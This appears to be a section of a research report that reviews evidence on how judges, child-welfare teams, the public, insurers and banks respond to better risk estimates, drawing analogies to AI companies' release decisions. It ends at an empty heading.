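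## What people do when they get better information and no extra protection

A judge who reads a defendant's risk score learns how dangerous it may be to release that person, but the score itself makes nobody safer. Weather forecasts and advice about disease also change what people believe about a danger without reducing it. Some drivers take more risk when they have better brakes. If people respond to better information in the same way, that would support the premise that a better estimate affects people's behavior as protection does.

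### Bail and home loans

If a judge releases more defendants after seeing risk scores, the judge may have concluded from the scores that the defendants are less dangerous, or may now accept more danger. Only the second explanation means the judge's threshold has risen. Simply comparing decisions with and without scores is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, measured beliefs and decisions separately. They analysed answers from 2,140 members of the American public recruited online, 1,040 for bail cases and 1,100 for applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, about half the participants saw a statistical model's risk score with every case. The bail score gave the chance that a defendant would miss their trial or get arrested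 before it, and the loan score the chance that a borrower would default. About three quarters of participants made decisions on 30 cases each. The rest estimated the risk in 40 cases each and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Green and Chen used separate groups of forecasters and deciders because asking people to estimate a risk could itself make them weigh it more heavily. For each case, they averaged the forecasters' estimates and used the result as the perceived risk for deciders who had seen the same information. They could then compare how deciders with and without a score treated cases with the same perceived risk, such as 30%.

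The models were only moderately accurate. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the loan model would rate the defaulter as riskier 69% of the time. Even so, the scores improved the forecasts. They lowered the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, closer to these borrowers' actual default rate of 15.3%. In the bail cases, the average estimate fell only from 40.6% to 38.9%, and the actual rate was 36%.

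In a simulation by Green and Chen, the lower risk estimates would have cut loan rejections from 22.2% to 14.9% if deciders had kept treating each level of perceived risk as before. But the scores also changed how deciders weighed risk, and including that change raised the simulated rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points, to 23.2%. In the experiment itself, rejections rose from 22.1% to 23.1%, which was not a statistically significant change.

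The table shows how often deciders detained a defendant or rejected a loan at the same perceived risk, according to Green and Chen's fitted curves.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Rejected, no score | Rejected, with score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
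| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

In the loan cases, the perceived risk at which an applicant had an even chance of rejection fell from about 69% to about 53%, although very few applicants seemed that risky. Participants learned that the loans were safer than they had thought and then tolerated less risk, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

The bail result is mixed. The perceived risk at which a defendant had an even chance of detention hardly changed, from about 46% to 45%, but deciders with a score detained more of the defendants who seemed dangerous and released more of those who seemed safe. Because most defendants were below that point, the overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. When perceived risk was low, deciders with a score accepted more risk than those without one.

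### Why did the loan deciders become stricter?

Green and Chen think a score draws attention to risk at the expense of other aims, such as helping poorer homeowners. The participants did not seem to notice this, since those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

Another possibility is that deciders compared applicants with one another. Someone who rejects roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants will still reject a fifth after learning that every applicant is safer than they seemed. The results fit this explanation fairly well. In Green and Chen's regression, an applicant whose perceived risk fell by 10 percentage points became 2.8 points more likely to be rejected. If the regression line is extended, rejection became less likely only for applicants whose perceived risk fell by more than about 17 points, which is close to the average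 fall of 14. An AI company that holds back its few most worrying systems each year, regardless of their absolute risk, would show the same pattern.

Deciders may also have paid less attention to the scores than forecasters, who could earn a bonus. Green and Chen doubt this, because the scores made rejection more likely for almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk had fallen. But if deciders had largely ignored the scores, chance alone would produce roughly that split. The experiment is good evidence that better estimates don't necessarily lead people to take more risk, but weaker evidence that they make people more cautious.

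### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing nonviolent offenders and sex offenders. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could ignore the scores.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores influenced judges. They compared offenders just on either side of the cutoffs, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Overall imprisonment did not change, however, because judges gave longer sentences to offenders with high scores, which offset the shorter sentences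 they gave to offenders with low scores.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people. One reason is that judges went easy on young offenders, whom they considered less to blame but who are the most likely to reoffend. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that if judges had followed the recommendations strictly, fewer people would have gone to prison but young offenders would have received longer sentences.

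Judges' sentencing of sex offenders looks more like risk compensation. The new rules permitted judges to exceed the usual range for high-risk offenders but included no similar permission to go below it for low-risk ones. Judges lengthened sentences for high-risk offenders but shortened them by more for low-risk offenders, so average sentences fell.

Judges may have concluded that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation unsatisfying, because the tool only ranked offenders and did not estimate how likely any of them was to reoffend. They suggest that a low score also protected the judge, who could point to it if an offender committed another crime after a short sentence. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose case featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

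If the hypothesis is right, an estimate can protect the person who makes the decision, as a seat belt protects a driver, without protecting the people the decision endangers. The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect and rests on interviews with judges and the lack of a better explanation. Most of the sex offenders were still in prison during the study period, so Stevenson and Doleac could not tell whether the shorter sentences led to more crime.

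### Child-welfare teams in Colorado

Douglas County, Colorado, gave randomly chosen child-welfare teams a score from 1 to 20 for each report of possible abuse or neglect. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Teams with access to the score looked at it after a first discussion and could then change their minds. A high score altered the outcome only twice, and both times the team became more cautious. In one case, a team that had planned to take no action on an allegation of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and took the missing evidence more seriously.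 In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family.

Team members found middling scores useless. One of them said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, so a team could have picked a percentage above which it would always investigate, but Eiermann and colleagues saw no team do this. Without a threshold, a team has no set percentage at which a more accurate number should change its decision.

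Nobody questioned a score that matched the team's view, but the team usually looked for faults in the tool when a score did not match. Some of the criticism was fair, because the score ignored the new report and relied on past records. Still, a company that hopes to release a system might be just as uncritical of a reassuring estimate.

The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the teams knew researchers were recording them. A larger trial in the same county found a similar shift towards caution. According to Eiermann and colleagues, workers who were given scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones.

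### Blame, and what changes when release is profitable

Officials deciding bail have good reason to fear a mistaken release more than a mistaken detention. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts about bail. Many worried about releasing someone who would go on to commit a crime, and judges in one county spoke of not wanting to appear in the next day's newspaper. They knew of no comparable public criticism for detaining someone who would have done no harm. Esthappan also cites research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges were more likely to be harsher than the risk score suggested after a released defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a violent crime.

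In this setting, judges cited a score when it supported what they wanted to do, and otherwise explained why they were departing from it. One judge admitted to using low scores to justify releasing people whom victims wanted locked up. Interviews don't show what caused the judges' decisions, but the judges' explanations fit the idea that scores protect them from blame.

Fear of blame could well explain the child-welfare teams' extra caution, since a worker who dismisses a report with a score of 20 would find that decision hard to defend if the child later came to harm. It can't explain the results of the loan experiment, because the participants had no voters or newspapers to fear.

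A judge gains little from releasing a defendant, but an AI company earns revenue from releasing a system and loses customers to rivals if it waits. A high risk estimate might restrain the company as it does a judge, because a written warning would look terrible after a disaster. A low estimate is more useful to the company than to the judge, since it helps justify a profitable release.

A reassuring estimate from a respected outsider could even raise the company's threshold. If the estimate helped the company defend itself in court, the company would bear less of the loss from an incident, and so would accept more risk even though the system was just as dangerous as before. The cautious officials are therefore a poor guide to how a company would respond to good news.

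### Weather forecasts and deaths

People who read a weather forecast decide for themselves how to act on it and bear most of the risk. A forecast of extreme heat may persuade someone to stay at home, and a milder forecast may persuade them to go out. More accurate forecasts could increase deaths if they encouraged more risky outings than they prevented.

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, tested this with records of every death in the mainland United States from April 2005 to July 2017. They matched the deaths to local temperatures and to the official forecasts from the day before. They then compared days with the same actual temperature but different forecast errors, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the weather. This method assumes that the remaining errors are as good as random. The results held up after adjustments for humidity, wind,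 pollution and official heat warnings.

Whether more accurate temperature forecasts save lives depends on the kind of precautions people take. Shrader and colleagues call precautions "appropriate" if they suit a particular temperature, so that a person who prepares for the wrong one is worse off whether the forecast was too high or too low. They call precautions "protective" if taking more of them lowers the risk of death. When precautions are protective, an exaggerated forecast accidentally saves lives because people take more of them, so correcting the forecast increases deaths.

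Mathematically, what matters is the shape of the curve that relates deaths to the forecast error. If the curve bends upwards, errors kill people on average, and the extra deaths are roughly

½ × curvature × variance of the errors.

If deaths rise or fall in proportion to the forecast error, the lives saved when forecasts exaggerate the danger offset the lives lost when forecasts understate it, so greater accuracy doesn't change the total number of deaths.

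Shrader and colleagues found that errors in temperature forecasts increase deaths on average. On the hottest days, a forecast that was 1°C too low led to 0.073 more deaths per 100,000 people over six days, compared with a normal rate of about 2.2 a day. A forecast that was 1°C too high had almost no effect, at 0.002. If both errors were equally common, they would cause an average of nearly 0.04 extra deaths per 100,000. On freezing days, the extra deaths came from forecasts that were too warm. They estimate that halving the typical error would save 2,200 American lives a year.

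People became less cautious when forecasts were reassuring. On very hot days, each degree taken off the forecast led people to spend about 40 more minutes on leisure, at the same actual temperature. But correcting exaggerated forecasts caused no detectable rise in deaths, and correcting forecasts that were too mild prevented deaths, so better information saved lives overall.

This encouraging result may not carry over to AI, because a deployer's main precautions are protective in Shrader and colleagues' sense. Restricting who can use a system usually reduces the harm it does to others, even if the restriction was unnecessary. A deployer that holds back because it overestimates the risk is therefore keeping people safe by accident, and an accurate estimate would remove that protection. Holding back also means losing some of the system's benefits, but that loss does not appear in a count of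 deaths or incidents.

### What people in Malawi did when they learned their risk of HIV

Several experiments have corrected people's beliefs about HIV without giving them any protection against it. In Malawi, most people greatly overestimate how easily the virus spreads. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, told adults in 35 randomly chosen villages the true annual risk of infection, which is about 10% for a person who regularly has unprotected sex with an infected partner. That is about 1 in 1,000 for each act. Adults in another 35 villages did not receive this information. Of the 1,503 people in the first survey, 1,292 answered a second survey one to four months later.

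On average, people who learned that the risk was lower had slightly more sex, as risk compensation would predict. But the tenth who had been most afraid cut their sexual activity by nearly 50%.

Kerwin explains this as fatalism. If each exposure carries a risk x, the chance of infection after n exposures is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

A woman who has had sex four times with an infected man and thinks the risk each time is 90% would be almost certain that she already had HIV. She would see no reason to be careful, because a fifth time would add less than 0.01 percentage points to her perceived chance of infection. If she learned that the risk was 1 in 1,000, she would realise that she was probably still healthy, and a fifth time would add about 0.1 points, making it seem about ten times as dangerous as before. For a woman who had believed the risk was 10%, learning this would reduce the added risk she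 perceives from a fifth time from 6.6 points to 0.1.

Kerwin's other results fit this account. The reversal was stronger among people who had been having more sex, and so had more past exposures to worry about. Fatalistic people who received the information also became more likely to report getting an HIV test. But Kerwin (2020) registered the trial eight years after running it, so the registration cannot show that the focus on the most fearful people predates the data. Kerwin had at least found signs of fatalism in the district in earlier research, and chose the site for that reason.

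Something like fatalism can affect an AI company that thinks in terms of marginal risk. Suppose the company believes that its rivals have a 90% chance of causing a disaster and that its own system would independently have a 10% chance. Releasing the system adds only 1 percentage point to the total risk. If the company learns that the rivals' chance is actually 20%, its release adds 8 points. The better news about the general danger would then give the company a reason to take more care.

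### Good news and bad news

For *Responding to risk*, Godlonton, Munthali and Thornton told a random selection from about 1,200 Malawian men that circumcision makes a man less likely to catch HIV. This was good news for the men who were already circumcised, and a warning to the uncircumcised men that they were less protected. The researchers found no evidence that the circumcised men took up riskier sex. J-PAL's *Responding to Risk* (2015) reports that the uncircumcised men cut back on risky sex, although they did not become more likely to get circumcised.

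A warning also changed behaviour in Kenya, where the economist Pascaline Dupas arranged for teenage girls to hear that older men were more likely than teenage boys to have HIV. The girls shifted from older partners to partners their own age. The information let them lower their risk without giving up relationships.

People sometimes become less careful after good news. Another Malawian experiment paid randomly chosen people different amounts to find out their HIV test results. *Learning from Others' HIV Testing* found that as more people in a community learned their results, others lowered their estimates of how many deaths AIDS caused and used condoms less, but did not have significantly more partners.

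Good news about one danger can also make people more careful about another. Many older Malawians are too pessimistic about how long they and others will live. According to *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors*, people aged 45 and over who were given accurate information about survival were less likely to have risky sex a year later. A main reason was that they now expected people with HIV to live longer, so they thought a new partner was more likely to be infected.

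In 1990 the economist Kip Viscusi reported that both smokers and non-smokers in the United States overestimated the risk of lung cancer from smoking, and that people who thought the risk was higher were less likely to smoke. An accurate figure might therefore lead more people to smoke. But smokers may also play down the danger to justify their habit, which would produce the same correlation. Correcting the figure for lung cancer alone could also make people's estimate of the overall danger less accurate, since smoking causes heart disease and other illnesses too.

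These studies count against the simplest version of the premise, because people who had underestimated a risk generally became more careful. Those who had overestimated it sometimes took more risk and sometimes did not change, and Kerwin's fatalists took less. If AI deployers respond similarly, whether better estimates embolden them would depend largely on whether their current estimates are too high or too low, which nobody knows.

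### The same estimate with less uncertainty

A better estimate may reduce uncertainty without changing the best guess. People then get no good or bad news, but they may still respond, because many dislike ambiguity.

Daniel Ellsberg's classic example has two urns, each with 100 balls. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins a prize, and they still prefer it when a black ball wins instead. They must be avoiding the uncertainty itself, because they can't believe that the second urn holds fewer than 50 balls of each color. Telling them that the second urn also holds 50 of each would make them more willing to draw from it, even though their best guess about its contents might not change.

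Professionals with money at stake also dislike uncertain probabilities. In a survey that Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros reported in 1993, insurance underwriters wanted higher premiums for hypothetical policies when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was well established, even though the best estimate was the same. Underwriters are a closer match for AI companies than judges are, because insurers make money by accepting risks.

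A firmer estimate can lead an insurer to accept more risk. Suppose a policy covers a loss of $1 million, and the insurer's best guess of the probability of that loss is 1%, within a range of 0.5% to 1.5%. The expected loss is $10,000. A cautious insurer might charge $12,500, halfway between that and the $15,000 expected loss at the top of the range. If a new study narrows the range to between 0.9% and 1.1%, the same rule gives a price of $10,500. A customer who would pay up to $11,000 can now buy the policy, so the insurer takes on a risk it previously priced too high for that customer, even though its best guess and its attitude to risk haven't changed.

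The insurer's caution can be rational. If it sells 1,000 such policies, the losses are otherwise independent, and the probability of a claim is known to be 1%, it expects 10 claims with a standard deviation of about 3. If the probability is the same for every policy but equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, it still expects 10 claims, but the standard deviation is almost 6. To cover claims up to two standard deviations above the average, it needs enough money for 16 claims in the first case and 22 in the second. Selling more policies does not remove the extra risk, because a mistake about the probability affects them all.

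An AI deployer faces a similar problem when thousands of customers use the same model, because if it underestimates the risk, it does so for all of them at once. The deployer therefore has good reason to keep a wide safety margin until a reliable test confirms its estimate, and may then release the model to more people.

Green and Chen's experiment offers only a hint about whether this happens with risk scores. They rejected the explanation that the scores had simply made participants more confident in their own estimates. Greater confidence could explain why participants deciding bail distinguished more sharply between safe and dangerous defendants, but it could not easily explain why those deciding loans rejected more applicants at every level of risk. Participants who saw scores also did not report more confidence. However, the survey question was about confidence in their decisions rather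 than in the risk figures, and the scores changed participants' best guess of the risk as well as their uncertainty about it.

The weather data are weak evidence of the opposite. Forecasts appeared to affect deaths less in counties where they were usually less accurate, and Shrader and colleagues think this is because people there found them less useful. People who trust a forecast more will act on it more, whether that means staying in or going out.

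Greater certainty does not lead every decision-maker to take more risk. In the example based on Trammell's model, a lab that did not know how safe its technology was gambled on the favourable possibility, and learning the truth made it safer on average. Firmer estimates encourage risk-taking mainly among people who had held back because they were unsure, like the underwriters. The evidence from the underwriters is also indirect, because they priced hypothetical policies and compared certain risks with uncertain ones, rather than seeing one estimate become firmer. A direct test would give AI deployers the same best guess with either a wide or a narrow range around it, and record how much they chose to release.

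## Bank risk models: lower estimates, larger positions

Unlike the insurance underwriters in that survey, who priced imaginary policies, banks put real money behind their risk estimates every day. They do so under limits that individual traders cannot change, and their later losses show how good the estimates were. If committees, limits and regulators keep organisations from taking more risk when their estimates change, banks are a good place to look for that effect.

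For trading, banks mostly use *value-at-risk*, usually the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution, it equals

2.33 × daily volatility × size of the position,

where volatility is the standard deviation of the daily change. Suppose a bank limits its value-at-risk to $10 million and estimates volatility at 2%. It may hold 10 / (2.33 × 0.02), or about $215 million. If the estimate falls to 1%, it may hold about $429 million under the same limit. When volatility returns to 2%, the larger position has a value-at-risk of $20 million, and the bank must sell half of it.

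The bank has not raised its threshold. If volatility really has halved, the bank is as likely to lose $10 million in a day as it was before. Because it treats its limit as a target, its larger positions have offset the whole improvement, as risk homeostasis predicts. But if the lower estimate is wrong and volatility is still 2%, the bank will lose more than $10 million on about 12% of days.

Value-at-risk also doesn't measure how large the losses are on the worst days. Two positions can each lose more than $10 million on 1% of days, even if one loses $11 million on those days and the other loses $500 million. Daníelsson (2001) points out in *The Emperor has no Clothes* that banks can therefore manipulate the reported figure with specially designed trades.

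### What large banks did when measured risk changed

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, studied the leverage of eight of the largest US banks and securities firms before and during the 2008 financial crisis. *Leverage* is a bank's total assets divided by its equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. If a bank always keeps its value-at-risk equal to its equity, its leverage doubles when the value-at-risk of each dollar of assets halves.

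Value-at-risk per dollar of assets was stable from 2001 until the start of 2007, then rose during the crisis to more than five standard deviations above its earlier average. Leverage fell by more than five standard deviations between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The ratio of value-at-risk to equity barely changed because the banks were reducing their assets about as fast as the risk per dollar of assets was rising.

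Over the whole period the response was weaker. Among the five investment banks, a 1% fall in measured risk went with a 0.4% to 0.5% rise in leverage, compared with 1% under a strict rule. At that rate, a bank whose measured risk halved would hold 30% to 40% more assets for the same equity. The extra assets would offset roughly a third of the fall in measured risk, much as the drivers offset part of the benefit of a safer car.

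These are correlations, and a booming economy can calm markets and also make lending more profitable. The limit on leverage may also come from outside the bank. In Adrian and Shin's explanation, creditors cap a bank's leverage to keep its chance of failure constant. AI deployers have no obvious equivalent of creditors who withdraw funding as measured risk rises, so they might expand as banks do when measured risk falls but not contract when it rises.

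The banks' estimates were also slow to reflect changes in risk. The volatility implied by options on the banks' shares peaked in December 2008, but the banks' value-at-risk per dollar of assets peaked six months later because they calculated it from past data. A bank that uses such an estimate can keep a large position for some time after the danger has returned.

### When many banks use similar models

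Daníelsson argues that financial risk forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can change what they predict, because prices depend on what banks do with the forecasts. If many banks use similar models, a rise in measured risk leads them all to sell the same assets. Their sales push prices down and make them more volatile, so measured risk rises again.

He thinks this happened in 1998, when Russia's financial crisis spread to other markets. Most financial institutions at the time used similar models, fitted to several fairly calm years. The volatility of some assets jumped from 16 to 40. Under a fixed value-at-risk limit, a bank would have had to sell 60% of such a position while its competitors were also looking for buyers.

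In the stock market crash of 1987, many investors used a hedging method called portfolio insurance, which works only if they can trade futures contracts as prices fall. When they all tried to make the same trades, the futures market stopped working properly. Regulation played no direct role in that crash, so similar methods and incentives can be enough to cause this kind of failure. Daníelsson still thinks that common rules make it worse, and concludes that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes".

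The same process can make a boom look safe. *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012) models banks that must keep enough capital to cover their value-at-risk. When the banks have plenty of capital, their trading makes prices less volatile than outside events alone would, which lets them borrow and buy more. After losses deplete their capital, prices become more volatile than outside events would make them.

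Records from Barclays, a large British bank, fit the first half of this account. Between 1992 and 2010, its total assets changed by hundreds of billions of pounds over some two-year periods, while its *risk-weighted assets*, which count risky assets more heavily than safe ones, barely moved. Danielsson and colleagues infer that measured risk fell as the bank grew. In the later *Perceived and actual risk*, Danielsson (2022) describes the risk that models predict as negatively correlated with actual risk.

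The theory is more convincing than the evidence for it, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 1998 if banks had used different models, and frightened investors would have sold risky assets anyway. Still, the theory describes how an accurate estimate can mislead. A bank may measure today's volatility correctly but be wrong about what volatility will be once it and its rivals have doubled their positions. An AI company could make the same mistake if it found that few people were trying to get round a safeguard and therefore released the model to many more people, some of whom had a stronger reason to try.

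### Banks that set their own capital requirements

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly equity, so that the owners bear losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed to give each kind of asset a fixed weight between 0% and 100% and to require capital equal to 8% of the weighted total. An unsecured loan of €100 to a company required €8 of capital, whether the company was solid or close to bankruptcy. Banks could therefore earn more interest by lending to the riskier company, without needing more capital.

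A new agreement, Basel II, let banks use their own models instead. A bank estimated each borrower's probability of default over the next year, and a formula turned this into a capital requirement. Germany introduced the system in 2007. For a borrower with a 0.38% probability of default, the formula gives about €5.20 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending.

Under this system a bank has a reason to want a low risk estimate, whether or not it is right. An estimate can become more accurate as the bank learns more about its borrowers. It can also fall because the borrowers are safer, because the bank has made a mistake, or because the bank has made choices to reduce its capital requirement. These can happen together, and an outsider who sees only a lower number cannot tell which has happened.

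Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested this by comparing different banks' estimates for the same company. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 large ones adopted the new system, moving their loans to it in stages as supervisors approved each model. Meanwhile, they also estimated default probabilities for loans still under the old rules, where the estimates did not affect capital. The same company often had one loan under each system, from different banks. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default in the same year, so their estimates should have been similar.

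Estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The lower estimates did not reflect safer borrowers, since actual defaults on loans under the new system exceeded the average prediction in every year from 2008 to 2012. For the same banks' loans under the old rules, predictions matched defaults in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards, so an unexpected recession would not explain the difference between the two groups of loans.

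The errors were largest for the loans that looked safest, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital.

| Predicted probability of default | Actual defaults relative to prediction | Capital per €100, from predictions | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
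| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the formula had used actual default rates.

The banks charged more interest on the loans under the new system, even to the same company in the same year, which suggests that their loan officers saw the risk. Banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same borrower. But Behn and colleagues had interest rates for only a small part of the sample, and they had to infer those from repayments and company accounts.

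A more innocent explanation is the same selection effect that makes the estimates for chosen AI systems too low. If several banks assess a company and the most optimistic one offers the best terms, that bank makes the loan and its estimate enters the records. The underestimation did come mainly from new loans, as we would expect if selection were the cause. But banks that deliberately lowered their estimates would also find it easier to do so on a new loan than to cut an existing estimate while a supervisor was watching. Behn and colleagues accept that selection may have contributed, but think the interest rates show that the banks knew about the risk.

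The banks that adopted the new system increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not. They increased it most to companies with low predicted default rates, as regulators had intended, but these were the companies whose risk the banks had most underestimated.

### Trading desks short of capital

Value-at-risk also helps determine how much capital a bank needs for its trading. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) tested whether banks report less risk when capital is scarce. They collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, and counted the days when a bank lost more than its reported value-at-risk.

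The count distinguishes taking more risk from misreporting it. A bank that doubles its trading should report twice the value-at-risk, and its losses should still exceed the reported figure on one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank should average 0.63 such days, known as *exceptions*, per quarter. The banks' average over the whole period was close to this, at 0.54, but it was only 0.09 from 2002 to 2006 and rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009.

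Sudden market turmoil would produce exceptions even at an honest bank, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the difference was more than four. Begley and colleagues calculate that a bank with one standard deviation less equity than an honest bank under-reports its risk by about 20%, though this figure depends on simplifying assumptions.

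They also found that reported risk followed past market volatility less closely when banks were short of capital. This suggests that banks used their freedom to choose a model's settings, such as how many years of price data to include. The evidence is indirect because outsiders cannot see those settings.

### Mortgage models that stopped working

A model can also fail without anyone shaping its results. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines American subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit records. After 2000, lenders increasingly sold these loans to investors. The investors could see a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house price, but not what a loan officer had learned in an interview.

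Two applicants can have the same credit score even though one works for a factory that is about to close. A lender that will keep the loan has good reason to find this out, while one that will sell it at a price based on the credit score has little reason to ask. As more lenders sold their loans, the borrowers at any given score became riskier.

Rajan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as lenders sold more loans. The error was larger for borrowers with little documentation, about whom an interview would have revealed the most. Falling house prices explain part of the error, but about half of it remained after the researchers updated the model over time and adjusted for prices. As a check, they fitted another model to early loans with little documentation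 and used it on loans from 1999 and 2000, before loan sales had become so common, and its average error was close to zero.

Later evidence weakens the claim that lenders' incentives were the main cause. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested default models on millions of mortgages from 2004 to 2016. The models still failed on loans made after 2008, when the private market for bundled mortgages had almost disappeared. Kiefer and Mayock think the link between borrower data and default risk changes with the economy. For example, a large loan relative to the house price is much riskier if prices are about to fall. Fitting the models to loans from both good and bad years made the simpler statistical model more stable but did little to help a machine-learning one.

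Both explanations are relevant to AI deployers. If a company tests its models and also has experienced staff examine each one, its test scores may predict harm well. If it then drops the staff examinations because the scores have been so reliable, the scores may become worse predictors of harm.

### Did better models make banks take more risk?

The bank evidence is strongest on lower risk estimates and on estimates that banks adjusted to meet requirements. The firms Adrian and Shin studied held more assets when measured risk was lower, and the German banks and trading desks appear to have understated their risk to reduce the capital they had to hold. None of these studies shows what a bank does when its estimate becomes more precise but no lower. The nuclear plants that raised their power output after installing better meters are a closer example of that case.

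Among the bank cases, the German one comes closest to the report's question, because the approved models were better than the others at ranking borrowers by default risk, but they were less accurate about the level of risk. A model that gives two companies default probabilities of 0.1% and 0.3%, when the true figures are 0.5% and 1%, has ranked them correctly. It is useful for choosing between them but dangerous for deciding whether either falls below a 0.4% threshold.

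Lending grew after these models arrived, but the better ranking may not have been the cause. At banks that used the new system, loans under it grew by about 8% more than loans still under the old rules, and their capital requirement was about one percentage point lower. Behn and colleagues note that in Britain, a one-point increase in capital requirements reduced loan growth by about 7 points. The lower requirement could therefore account for most of the extra lending in Germany, even if the banks learned nothing from the models.

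There is also a good case for the models. The old rules rewarded banks for choosing the riskiest company in each category, and the new ones encouraged them to look for safer borrowers. Before a model was approved, a bank had to show that it had used it internally for at least three years, and afterward the bank had to check it every year. If the models led banks to lend more to sound companies that they had neglected under the old rules, the extra lending may have been worth some loss of stability. Behn and colleagues did not try to weigh these benefits against the loss of stability.

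On trading desks, a value-at-risk limit makes a bank cut its position when measured risk rises, whatever its traders believe. The large American firms reduced their leverage sharply in 2008. This protected each firm, although its sales may have harmed the others. A fixed limit on position size would not have forced those sales, but it would have let a firm keep the same position as that position became more dangerous.

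This partly supports the claim that organisations behave like drivers with better brakes. Limits and committees did not stop banks from expanding when measured risk fell. In a value-at-risk system, the limit itself allows a larger position when the risk estimate falls. Greater accuracy has that effect only if it lowers the estimate that the bank compares with its limit.

### Penalties for failed back-tests

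Regulators expected banks to understate their risk, so they compare reported value-at-risk with later results, a procedure called *back-testing*. Each day a bank loses more than its estimate counts as an exception. A bank's basic capital requirement for trading is three times its ten-day value-at-risk. If it has five or more exceptions in a year, the multiplier rises, up to four at ten exceptions, and supervisors examine the model more closely. After ten exceptions, they can suspend the model.

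The higher multiplier is a weak penalty on its own. A bank that under-reports its risk by a quarter and gets the maximum multiplier needs no more capital than an honest bank with no penalty, because 0.75 × 4 = 3. The higher requirement also takes effect later, when raising capital may be easier. Deterring under-reporting therefore depends in large part on the closer examination and the threat of suspension.

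Small distortions are hard to detect as well. If returns follow a normal distribution and each day is independent, a bank that under-reports its risk by 10% can expect between four and five exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, and has about an even chance of staying below five. A bank that under-reports by 20% can expect about eight, and stays below five about one year in ten. A bank that reports accurately can expect 2.5, but will have five or more by chance about one year in ten.

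The penalties may have worked in calm years. Banks had very few exceptions from 2002 to 2006, which suggests that they overstated their risk, and Begley and colleagues think this may partly reflect a wish to avoid scrutiny. The deterrent seems weaker for banks that already had several exceptions. Banks with four to eight in the previous three quarters, which could expect a penalty anyway, averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. Poor models could produce the same pattern, and only 24 quarterly reports came from the first group. But Begley and colleagues found a similar gap among banks close to the dividing line, whose models they would expect to be of similar quality.

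Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks also made the test easier by comparing value-at-risk with profits that included fees, commissions and revenue from trading within the day. If a bank with a value-at-risk of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions but earns $2 million in fees, it records a loss of $9 million, which does not count as an exception. Frésard and colleagues show that this practice can lead regulators to accept faulty models and can significantly reduce required capital.

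### Limits that do not depend on the bank's estimate

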